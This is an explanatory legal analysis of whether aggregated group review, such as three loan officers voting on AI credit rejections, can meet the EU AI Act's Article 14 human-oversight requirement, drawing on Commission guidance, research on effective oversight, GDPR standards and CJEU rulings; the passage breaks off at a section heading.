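# Can aggregated group review satisfy the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement for high-risk AI?

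## What the AI Act requires of human overseers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on AI, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses and sets its strictest requirements, including human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. A company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, and an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people who are fit to do it. The Act does not settle whether several people can oversee a system together by voting, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

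Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess applications for consumer credit, and the system rejects one. Three members of staff each read the file and vote on whether to uphold the rejection. Two vote to uphold it and one votes to overturn it, so the applicant gets no loan. The reviewer who thought the system was wrong could not correct it without persuading a colleague. Has the bank overseen its system in the sense the Act requires?

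Group review here means any arrangement in which several people judge the same AI output or case and a fixed rule combines their judgments into one result. The bank uses a simple majority, but it could have required unanimity to overturn the system's output, or let a single objection overturn it. An overseer is a natural person (a human being, not a company or public body) assigned to oversee a high-risk system.

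### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The first is under Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product-safety laws covering products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. The second is under Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, as its maker describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents.

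The bank's system counts as high-risk under Annex III, which covers systems meant to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission counts consumer credit and mortgages as essential services but leaves out leisure and travel loans, premium credit cards and margin trading. A system used for both essential and non-essential lending is high-risk. The category excludes systems that score only companies and those whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud.

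Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk classification through what the Commission calls a filter. It applies to systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. On the Commission's reading, a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparatory work. The filter does not apply to any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their economic situation. A credit score built from income and payment history closely fits that description.

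Under the draft guidelines, the bank cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its system is merely advisory because three people make the final decision. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which adding people does not change, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The level of human involvement can help to show that a system's task really is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring a person to be involved. The oversight duty therefore still applies, and group review is a possible way to meet it.

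The same draft contains one of the Commission's few descriptions of good human review. It concerns systems that compare a completed human decision with earlier ones, which may qualify for the filter only if nobody changes the decision because of the comparison "without proper human review". The Commission describes proper review as "meaningful and comprehensive", with the reviewer considering the AI's result together with the material behind the original human assessment. This passage interprets Article 6, not the oversight article, but a reviewer who votes after glancing at a score would fall well short of the standard it describes.

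### Who has to do what

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider builds the system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then sells it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its authority in a professional capacity. In the example, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the bank. A bank that built its own scoring system and put it into service under its own name would be both.

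Article 14 is mainly about design, so it falls on the provider. Article 26(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to choose human overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to ensure they get the support they need. For a panel of loan officers, competence and training concern what the reviewers know about lending and about the system. Authority concerns what the bank lets them do with their conclusions, and support presumably includes enough time to reach them.

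Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to decide how to use its own staff and resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A bank may presumably decide how many people review a file and how they share the work. It probably cannot use that freedom to replace a measure the provider has specified, because Article 26(1) separately requires it to follow the instructions for use.

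Deployers must also monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. A financial institution that complies with the internal-governance rules of EU financial law counts as having met the monitoring duty. Article 26(2) has no similar exception, so the institution must still find overseers who meet that article's requirements.

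### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 sets out the basic requirement that high-risk systems be designed and developed, with suitable interface tools, so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. This covers both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Accuracy is not an aim in itself. A credit model might predict defaults well on average and still discriminate against a group of applicants, and a panel that checked only the accuracy of its predictions would miss that discrimination.

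Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a loan-screening system could build a screen that withholds the AI's verdict until the reviewer has entered their own. It could also instruct the bank using the system to have two trained loan officers check every rejection.

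Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) "remain aware" of the tendency to rely automatically, or too heavily, on its output;
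- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The first three abilities concern what overseers know and keep in mind, and the last two concern what they can do. The paragraph refers to overseers in the plural and does not specify whether each overseer must have all five abilities or whether it is enough for the group to have them collectively. On the bank's panel, any two reviewers can reverse a rejection together, but no reviewer can do so alone.

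The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" also makes the list less strict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) interprets it to mean that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full, so someone has to judge each case on its facts. The paper values this flexibility but criticizes the legal uncertainty it creates. It also finds the list uneven, because the measures range from something as concrete as a stop button to something as hard to pin down as an understanding of the system's limitations.

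Paragraph 5 is the only part of the article that specifies how many people must be involved. It applies to remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. A deployer may not act on such an identification unless at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. With exactly two verifiers, one refusal blocks the action. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

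The two-person check may be light in practice. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically. Paragraph 5 does not bind a lender, and the article leaves open what, if anything, that paragraph implies for other kinds of system.

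### When the duties begin, and what guidance exists

None of these duties binds the bank yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

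The new dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the legislator did not tie the dates to when technical standards are ready, even though late standards were one reason for the delay. Under a transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a scoring system in early 2027 and leaves the design alone might therefore run it for years without having to provide human oversight under Article 14.

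There is little official guidance on Article 14. The European Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, but they only address whether a system is high-risk. They are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission intends to issue further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the most natural place for an official interpretation of Article 14.

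Neither final classification guidelines nor any guidance on Article 14 itself appears to have come out by the beginning of December 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still described the classification guidelines as a draft. Later that month, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was seeking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental-rights impact assessments that certain deployers of Annex III systems must carry out.

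A financial supervisor may be the first to give an official view on a case like the bank's. According to Legal 500, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, will be responsible for AI systems used in connection with regulated financial services, while the Federal Network Agency acts as the central authority for the rest.

### What "effective" can mean

What the Act requires of overseers depends mostly on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). The Act does not define the word or set a numerical threshold, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch. Until a court or the Commission defines it, the fullest accounts of its meaning come from researchers.

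Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, gave an early account of human oversight as the Act neared adoption. They start from the idea that oversight exists to mitigate risk, and identify four things a person would need in order to mitigate it.

An overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where people ignore the overseer's decisions by default. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The third requirement is self-control, the capacity to decide on a course of action and carry it through. A monitoring job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander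 does not allow for it. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A loan officer whose bonus depended on keeping defaults low might meet the other three requirements and still be reluctant to reverse a doubtful rejection.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Most of these conditions correspond to parts of Article 14(4). The powers to override and to stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand and interpret correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct counterpart in the legal text. Article 14(4) also has a gap, in that it mentions the system's output but not its input, and a reviewer who sees a credit score without the data behind it may have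 little basis for judging it.

Two features of this account matter for a voting panel. First, effectiveness is a matter of degree, and "effective" means effective enough in the context, with the level left open. Second, the definition describes an individual. Several people can each be responsible for the same risk, but for simplicity the definition leaves out responsibility held by a group as such. According to the account, it could be adapted to include this. Anyone who applies the definition to the bank's three reviewers has to decide whether to test each reviewer or the panel.

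*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer definition, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. In this activity, "one or more people" monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The definition therefore allows for groups, and the paper's template for documenting oversight has users state whether individuals or a team carry it out.

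They judge effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways of achieving it. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, people identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, people intervene on bad outputs and trust good ones, and at best people and AI together outperform either alone. Reviewing loan rejections involves at least error detection.

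A panel can satisfy one of these two accounts and fail the other. Three reviewers with full powers, good training and good intentions might still miss nearly every wrongful rejection because the system's mistakes are hard to see. Another panel might reverse many of them even though no member could do so alone. Article 14 gives some support to both accounts, since paragraph 2 is about reducing risk and paragraph 4 is about what overseers are enabled to do. A cautious deployer would plan to satisfy both.

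### Measuring reviewers, and the forms of group review

Judging a panel by its results requires two figures. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer or group identifies as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Suppose the bank's system turns down 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and the panel overturns 60 of the wrongful rejections and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Its catch rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Neither figure means much without the other, because a panel that overturned every rejection would catch every error. Both rates also depend on how the panel combines its votes. Given the same votes on the same files, a rule that lets one objection overturn a rejection will overturn at least as many wrongful rejections, and at least as many sound ones, as a majority rule.

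A bank seldom learns which loan rejections were wrong, because the applicants it rejected never get the chance to repay. One way around this is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and check whether reviewers catch them.

The most familiar threat to the catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It is the only psychological effect that Article 14 names. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then quite rational for people to attend to something else, and they can become careless after a long run without bad consequences. People who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs.

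How much a group helps against any of this depends partly on how independent the reviewers are, meaning how little one reviewer's mistakes help predict another's on the same case. Forms of group review differ in what each reviewer knows about the others' opinions before giving their own.

With separate votes, as at the bank, reviewers judge the case without seeing each other's answers. This keeps them from copying one another, but all three may still lean the same way if each has seen the AI's rejection first. In a second-reader procedure, one loan officer reaches a verdict, and another sees it and confirms or changes it. This is cheap and fits easily into an ordinary workflow, but the second reader starts out knowing both the AI's opinion and the first officer's. In a deliberating panel, the reviewers discuss the file before they decide. Someone who has spotted a problem can explain it to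 the others, but a senior or confident colleague can also persuade that person to drop it.

The remaining form counts the AI as a voter. If the AI and two employees each have one vote, the AI's rejection of an applicant stands as soon as one employee agrees with it. In one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case separately. A second person decides only if they disagree, so if both reject the applicant, no one else reviews the case. For a yes-or-no question, the result is the same as a majority vote among the three.

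## The case for accepting group review

The main reason to accept the bank's panel as human oversight is that three people voting may protect loan applicants from harm better than one loan officer deciding alone, and so would do more of what Article 14 requires. The Act's wording is also compatible with a panel, since it refers to overseers in the plural and lets the form of oversight vary with the risk and the setting. Nobody appears to have made the whole argument for voting panels, but legal scholars, researchers on collective judgment and an EU supervisory body have supplied parts of it.

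### Judging oversight by its results

In the earlier example, the panel overturned 60 of the system's 100 wrongful rejections. Suppose a single officer with full power to reverse any decision would have overturned only 40, with the same false-alarm rate. The officer would have more power over each file than any member of the panel, but 20 more people would be wrongly denied a loan. Judged by results, the panel is therefore the better form of oversight.

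Article 14(2) describes human oversight as a means of preventing or minimising risks, which supports judging group review by whether it does that. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness in the Act, points out that the Act does not explicitly name human autonomy as a purpose of oversight. If oversight were meant to protect an individual's control over the machine for its own sake, it would be hard to defend a procedure that lets two colleagues outvote that individual, however many errors it caught.

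The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes "at least one human operator" in its definition of oversight and sets no upper limit. The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation, so the bank could cite the paper as a sensible account of what oversight is for, but not as authority on Article 14.

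If compliance depends on results, someone has to measure them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseers have had training, whether they know about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test would have the overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they noticed its errors and overrode the outputs they should have. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one even if its overseers catch no errors. Tests show whether oversight works, but they take money and expertise, the findings may not apply in other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as staff and systems change.

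A panel like the bank's would probably do better in a test of its results than on a checklist. The bank could tell a regulator how many wrongful rejections its oversight stops, but it would have to report that not every overseer can override the system.

However, some of the harms in Article 14(2) are hard to count. As Langer and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so a panel might look effective under one and ineffective under another. Article 14 as adopted also contains no requirement to test empirically whether human oversight can prevent harmful outcomes, although *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposed Act, recommended such testing.

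### What the wording allows

The plural "natural persons", which appears in both Article 14(1) and Article 26(2), is weak evidence by itself that the Act permits group review. Laws often use the plural to cover one person as well as several, and the wording would equally fit a bank with three overseers, each in sole charge of different files. The plural shows that the Act allows more than one overseer, but not that several may share one decision.

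Article 14's flexible terms offer stronger support for group review. Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and prescribes no form of organisation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) shows how broadly this might be read. It defends a kind of oversight that Article 14 never mentions, in which people set limits on what an AI agent may do before it acts, and matches its features to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). It also argues that if watching and reacting is not effective enough, the effectiveness requirement obliges providers to design for this other kind as well. Supporters of panels could similarly argue that where one reviewer demonstrably misses too much, effectiveness itself may require more than one.

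The EDPS has already recommended something close to group review. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a "4 eyes principle", under which more than one person independently oversees decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. The checklist also includes a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between overseers and a record of how often they agree. A tie-breaker implies that one overseer can be overruled, as a dissenter on the bank's panel is.

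The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions and says it is not a formal compliance test. Still, it would be odd if a practice the EDPS recommends for serious decisions by EU bodies counted against a bank making serious decisions about its customers.

### Designing for overseers who may fail

The argument so far shows at most that the Act permits group review. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) offers a reason to want it. Human overseers can fail because they lack competence. They may trust the machine too much or too little, or not understand how it works. They can also fail because of bad incentives, such as time pressure, boredom or a financial interest in the outcome. Laux advises designers of oversight to assume that both kinds of failure will happen and to build in protection, instead of relying on overseers to be capable and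 well-meaning.

The idea comes from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies can earn people's trust because they institutionalise distrust. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers all allow for the possibility that officials may prove untrustworthy. Laux applies this first to public bodies but thinks it can also be relevant to private companies.

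Laux also separates overseers by when they can affect a decision. First-degree overseers take part in making it and can change the initial outcome. Second-degree overseers can only correct it afterwards, as auditors and appeal bodies do. A Meta moderator who first decides whether a post comes down is a first-degree overseer. Meta's Oversight Board, whose five-member panels review such decisions, is a second-degree overseer. The bank's panel is first-degree if no rejection goes out before the vote, but it would be second-degree if the bank sent the system's rejections automatically and the panel only heard complaints.

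Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from Sztompka's longer list of democratic principles. The table shows how Laux expects each to affect the two kinds of failure.

| Principle | What it involves | Lack of competence | Bad incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons and evidence that the overseers can do the job | Helps | Helps |
| Periodical mandates | Rotating auditors so that they do not come to depend on a client | May make it worse, because auditors need time to build up expertise | Helps |
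| Collective decisions | Having several people decide together | May help | Helps |
| Limited competence of institutions | Having oversight bodies check one another so that none gains too much power | May help | Helps |
| Justiciability and accountability | Complaints, appeals and possibly liability when oversight fails | Helps | Helps |
| Transparency | Openness about whether human oversight is real, how it works and how well it performs | Helps | Helps |

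Periodical mandates and limited competence apply only to second-degree oversight. The other four, including collective decisions, apply to both degrees.

Laux's paper, published in October 2023, analysed a draft of the Act. The Council and the Parliament had each proposed changes to the Commission's text, and it was unclear whether Article 14 would cover second-degree oversight at all. The Parliament wanted paragraph 1 to require that a thorough investigation be possible after an incident, which would have helped to bring second-degree oversight under Article 14. The adopted paragraph does not include those words, so it gives somewhat less support to a panel that only hears complaints than to one that votes before a rejection goes out.

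### Why groups help more against bad motives

A panel is harder to corrupt than one person. Laux cites the criminologist John Braithwaite's remark that having twelve jurors instead of one builds in distrust of jurors who might be corruptible. He suggests that the Act's two-person rule for biometric identification may serve a similar purpose. On the bank's panel, an officer who wants to protect a bonus or go home early cannot uphold a wrongful rejection without a second vote. If each of the three officers independently had a one-in-ten chance of voting to uphold it for such a reason, the chance of at least two doing so on the same file would be just under 3%.

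Laux is less confident that a group makes up for a lack of competence. A group can do so if it has more than two members. Combining their judgments under a rule may cancel out their individual biases. People with varied experience and ways of solving problems may even outperform experts in favourable conditions. But groups can also amplify their members' errors.

Suppose each of three reviewers, judging separately, has a 60% chance of spotting a certain kind of wrongful rejection. A majority of them will spot it about 65% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, a majority will spot it about 35% of the time, and the bank would catch more of these errors with one reviewer. Majority voting therefore reduces the effect of a weakness that few reviewers have, as is usually the case with dishonesty, but increases the effect of one that most of them share. Colleagues with the same training, for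 example, may all misunderstand a credit model in the same way.

The same reasoning limits the claim about incentives. If a bank pays all three officers a bonus for keeping defaults low, each has a reason to uphold rejections, and hiring a fourth officer on the same terms would not help. Laux's confidence seems justified for pressures on individuals, but less so for pressures from the organisation that employs the whole panel.

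*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) raises a further difficulty by distinguishing people whose contribution is necessary for a decision from people who stand outside the process and can correct it. It treats human oversight as a corrective role. On this account, someone who has to click "approve" on every file is part of the process, and clicking alone does not make them an overseer. The same applies to the bank's reviewers if it issues no rejection without a panel vote.

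The same people can hold both roles if they have the preparation and means to monitor the system and step in. Where front-line staff are too close to the process, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation. They do not try to define the Act's terms, so the bank need not accept their classification. It would still be sensible to have someone outside the panel watch the overall pattern of rejections, which three people voting on one file at a time could easily miss.

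### Combining judgments instead of giving advice

In the usual arrangement, an AI system recommends a decision and one person accepts or rejects it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this relies on people to tell good advice from bad, which they do poorly. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. If people and the AI instead judge each case separately and a rule combines their answers, people need to be good at the task itself but don't have to assess the AI's advice.

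Berger and colleagues tested this on ten sets of recorded decisions from tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared the advice arrangement with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person breaks ties. The tree was more accurate in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

That is good evidence for combining separate judgments if the aim is to get more decisions right, but much weaker evidence for group review as oversight, because the gain came from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the tree reached the correct answer less often than people given the AI's advice, by about 12 percentage points. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but overseers are needed largely for the other 23%. The tree also effectively gives the AI a vote. The study did not test having three people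 judge each file separately, which would apply the same principle without giving the AI a vote.

### What the rules have to prevent

Even on this view, not every group is acceptable. Members may follow whoever gives an opinion first, and discussion can push a group towards a more extreme version of what most members already thought. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. This cannot happen while the bank's panel only upholds or overturns decisions, but it might if the panel could also ask the applicant for more documents. One majority might prefer approving the loan to asking for documents, another asking to rejecting, and a third rejecting to approving. The result would then depend on the order of the votes.

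For these reasons, Laux holds that collective decisions need carefully crafted rules on matters such as whether a majority is enough and whether members vote or discuss the case until they agree. The bank could have its officers vote separately first, then discuss only the files they disagree on.

Sharing a task can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility for it. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system and found this risk with just two designated overseers. They saw a need for clearer roles.

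A group also needs the power to change how the system is used. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A panel of loan officers would have the same problem if its votes did not bind the bank, however good its judgment.

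### The facts the argument needs

The case for the bank's panel depends on several factual claims, and the bank would need evidence for each. The most important is that the panel catches more harmful errors than a single reviewer would, without overturning so many sound decisions that it does harm of its own. A fair comparison has to hold staff time equal, because one officer who spends fifteen minutes on a file might do better than three who spend five minutes each. The errors also have to be the kind Article 14(2) covers, so a panel that caught many arithmetic mistakes but few discriminatory rejections would not qualify.

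The reviewers' mistakes and motives must also differ enough for one reviewer to correct another, and must still differ after months of working together on the same system. Finally, a reviewer who spots a problem must be able to change the outcome often enough to matter. If the other two nearly always side with the AI, the panel is no better than a single reviewer who does the same.

Even good evidence on all of this would not settle the legal question of whether Article 14(4)(d) gives each overseer a personal power to override the system. If it does, a panel could be excellent at catching errors and still not comply with the Act.

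## The case against: oversight belongs to named people or to the institution

Someone could deny that the bank's panel provides human oversight even if it stops more wrongful rejections than a single loan officer would. One possible reason is that oversight has to rest with identifiable people who understand the case and can change its outcome. Another is that checking outputs one at a time is the wrong way to control an AI system, however many people do it. These objections conflict, since the first demands more of individual reviewers and the second holds that the law already expects too much of them.

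### What a vote leaves out

Reviewers can understand enough between them to decide a case correctly and still vote for the wrong result, because counting votes does not combine what they know. Suppose the system rejects an applicant after counting a debt she has repaid and missing part of her income. One reviewer notices only the debt and another only the income, and each reasonably thinks that a single mistake of that size would not change the result. The third notices neither. All three vote to uphold the rejection, although anyone who had seen both mistakes would have overturned it.

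Under majority voting, two reviewers who glance at the score and assume that someone else will read the file can also outvote a colleague who spent twenty minutes reading it. The bank's records would still show that three people had reviewed the case.

Oversight may also have purposes that a vote serves badly even when it reaches the right answer. *Better together* describes two, accountability and empathy. An AI system has no legal personality, so the law puts natural persons in a position to answer for what it does. Empathy can also change how a person is treated. In the article's example, a teacher talks to a student with poor results, learns that the student has an undiagnosed illness or looks after siblings, and offers extra time or another form of assessment. A loan officer who spoke to an applicant might similarly learn that a run of missed payments dated from a stay in hospital. Panel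 members who only read files and submit votes don't have such conversations.

### What data protection authorities expect of a reviewer

The legal support for this objection comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

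In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, proposed draft guidelines on what kind of human involvement counts. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the draft requires involvement to be meaningful and not just a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* adds that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

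The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, kept this approach. The UK regulator ICO quotes EDPB guidance that calls for a review by "someone who has the appropriate authority and capability" to alter the outcome.

National authorities have since added detail. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the Dutch guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, not just those the algorithm uses. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, recently issued a preventive warning, not a penalty, to a company that planned to score and rank job applicants with AI and leave the final decision to a person. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, the AEPD expects that person to be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion that the tool has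 not determined in advance.

None of the three members of the bank's panel can change a decision alone, so the panel clearly fits poorly with the phrase "someone who has the authority". But the singular proves little here, as does the plural "natural persons" in Article 14. The authorities were telling organisations not to use powerless or inattentive reviewers, and they probably had one reviewer per case in mind. The demand for a thorough assessment is a stronger objection to the panel. If two of the three votes came from people who had looked only at the score, it would be difficult to call the majority's decision a thorough assessment.

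It is also uncertain how far the GDPR standard applies to the AI Act. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) uses Article 14 of the AI Act to help explain human intervention under the GDPR, rather than using the GDPR to interpret the Act. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, reports that the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggested organisations planning oversight under the Act can use the GDPR's requirement of meaningful involvement as a guide.

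Using either law to interpret the other makes sense, because both address whether people have real influence over what a machine does to someone. But Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions in which people have no meaningful part, while Article 14 of the AI Act applies even if people make every final decision, and also covers monitoring and stopping the system. A panel could therefore satisfy the GDPR but not the AI Act. The reverse is less likely, since a court would be unlikely to call oversight effective if data protection authorities regarded the same votes as token gestures.

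The bank cannot put this question off until the Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, because the GDPR already applies. The GDPR may change, however, since the EU is still negotiating amendments to it (Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, 2026, *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*).

More official guidance may come first. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* reports that in November 2026 the EDPB chose recruitment using AI as the topic for its members' coordinated enforcement in 2027. Companies that use panels to check AI rankings of job applicants may therefore hear from a data protection authority before anyone enforces Article 14 against them.

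### The ruling on passenger data

In *Ligue des droits humains*, decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how people must check automated matches. The case concerned an EU directive under which airlines send booking data to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit automatically compares the data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five of every six people identified this way were false matches.

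The Court accepted the scheme, but only on a narrow interpretation of the directive. It held that the scheme's suitability essentially depended on the human check working properly. The unit must review every match individually by non-automated means, looking for false matches and discriminatory results. It may not pass on a match if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe the processing leads to discrimination. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the unit must document its reviews. Any authority that acts against a passenger must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to the automated one.

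The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review. One of its reasons was that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a match, which could make the human review pointless.

In this judgment, "individual review" means reviewing each match rather than review by a single person, as the phrase might suggest. The Court placed the duty on the unit and referred to the "agents" who carry it out, and nothing in its reasoning rules out three agents judging the same match. The Court did require that reviewers have criteria and be able to find out enough to apply them, so three votes on an unexplained score would fail however the votes were combined.

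The ruling carries over to the AI Act only by analogy. The Court was interpreting a directive on the mass screening of travellers in light of the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, and a private lender is in a different position. The Court's exclusion of self-learning systems cannot apply generally under an Act that sets conditions for using machine learning in high-risk areas. But Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, and it calls for overseers who can interpret a system's output. A court interpreting "effectively" could easily borrow the ruling's idea that a human check must be able to find the machine's mistakes.

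### The ruling on credit scores

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, is closer to the bank's situation. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

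The Court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the lender generally could not explain a score it had not calculated.

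The Court looked at how much the score determined the outcome, even though a bank made the final decision. On that approach, having three people vote on each rejection would not help the bank if the votes almost always followed the system. In the earlier example, the panel overturned 105 of 1,000 rejections, so nearly 90% of them stood. The Court set no percentage threshold, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous because careful reviewers of a very accurate system would also agree with it most of the time. The bank would need to show that its reviewers disagreed with the system when it was wrong.

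The judgment decided when Article 22 applies and mentioned human intervention only as one of the safeguards that must then be available, so it doesn't settle what adequate human review involves. Part of its reasoning also depended on different companies producing the score and making the loan decision, whereas the bank runs its own scoring system. *Better together* treats both rulings as linking human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions, but the passenger-data case supports that link much more directly.

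### A group of people with full authority

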